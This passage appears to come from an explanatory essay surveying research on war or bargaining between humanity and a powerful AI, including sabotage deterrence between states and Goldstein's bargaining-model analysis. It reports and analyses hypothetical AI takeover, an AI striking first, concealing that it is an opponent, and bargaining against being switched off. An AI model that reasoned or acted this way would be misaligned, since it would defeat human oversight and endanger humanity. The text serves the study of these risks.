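Governments might do better to act before an AI became strong. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage such projects, with methods ranging from secret cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They think sabotage is relatively easy and the great powers are already in this situation. The threat of sabotage could also help against a rogue AI, because each state has a reason to stop a rival from losing control of one.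 They recommend building data centres away from cities and letting other states see what happens inside them.

Katzke and Futerman are more worried about where such threats lead. A state falling behind might attack data centres and chip factories, using conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up fighting. Such a war could stop a dangerous AI, but it could also leave humanity divided and give an AI a choice of allies. Katzke and Futerman think states would prefer mutual restraint if each could check that the others were complying.

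*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, describes eight scenarios. AI development halts in two of them, and in another, "The AGI Coup", the United States and its adversaries all lose power. Pavel, Ke and colleagues chose the scenarios for importance rather than likelihood, so the list does not indicate how often governments would succeed in stopping an AI.

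### Why fight instead of making a deal?

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Goldstein explains this with the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995.

Suppose an AI and humanity both want a prize worth 100, such as control of the world's computers and factories. The AI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to the AI and 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to humanity. Any split that gives the AI more than 80 and less than 100 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

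More generally, if the prize is worth *V*, the AI wins with probability *p*, and war costs the AI *a* and humanity *h*, both sides prefer peace whenever the AI's share *x* satisfies

*pV* − *a* < *x* < *pV* + *h*.

The range is *a* + *h* wide, which is the total the two sides save by not fighting. Humans would still do badly out of such a deal, and could be disempowered without a war. In the example they would keep less than 20 percent of the control, and an AI with the rest might be able to make all the important decisions.

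Goldstein applies the model to AIs about as powerful as humans. He thinks it does not apply to far stronger ones, just as people do not bargain with the ants they step on. If the AI were certain to win and would lose only 0.1 by fighting, it would accept no less than 99.9, and humans would have almost nothing to bargain with. The model is therefore most relevant before an AI has a decisive lead.

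Even then, a deal may fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If humans believe they have a 40 percent chance, they will expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from a war and refuse anything less. The AI still wants at least 80, so the two demands add up to 110, and there is only 100 to divide. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 percent.

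Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree widely about each side's chances of winning, because nobody has fought such a war before, scores on AI tests can't be converted into odds of victory, and each side may analyse the evidence differently. Some people may assume that AIs will always be docile and therefore feel certain of winning. The AI could correct them by demonstrating what it can do, but if it showed that it could break into a computer system, people could repair the flaw it had used. A hidden AI would have a bigger problem, since it could not bargain without revealing that it was an opponent.

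*Shifts in power* can cause a war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose humanity and an AI have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Humanity has a 70 percent chance of winning now but only a 10 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to humanity. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and 20 next year, because the AI will then be able to insist on the 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 it could expect from a war. Humanity does better by attacking now, even if the AI offers it everything this year.

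A promise from the AI could in principle prevent this war, but the AI would later have no reason to keep it. If the AI gave humanity all 100 this year and 40 next year, humanity would get 140 and the AI would get 60, more than the 50 it could expect from fighting now. Next year, though, the AI could get 80 by fighting. Goldstein's examples of countries acting before a rival grew stronger include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The AI might also foresee a human attack and strike first.

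A bargain between humans and an AI can itself shift power between them. If they negotiate over whether people may switch the AI off, or whether it may improve itself, the side that gets its way will be stronger in every later negotiation. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground is a military advantage. He cites Fearon's argument that rational sides can often negotiate through a gradual shift in power, which makes sudden jumps in AI capability especially dangerous.

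A lack of *focal points* could make a war harder to limit. A focal point is an obvious place to stop that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline, a national border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

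Human armies can reach that level of confidence partly because they have similar things to lose. Each side has cities and civilians, and if one side spares the other's, the other has a reason to do the same. An AI might have neither, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return. Biological weapons would also threaten only humans.

Goldstein suggests limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow and measuring them better. He also suggests giving AIs property and the right to make contracts, so that they would have more to lose from a war, and considers giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica. Trade and property would make peace more attractive to an AI of roughly human strength, but they would also give it money, machines and a safe place to operate. If it later became much stronger, these concessions would leave it better placed for a war.

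### Losing control without a conflict

The argument about shifting power gives humans a reason to fight early, when their chances are best. But they may well not act on it, because each step in handing AIs more of the economy might not seem worth a fight. Control could then pass to AIs without a conflict, as Tivy expects. People who later tried to take control back might depend on the same AIs for information about what was happening inside their own factories.
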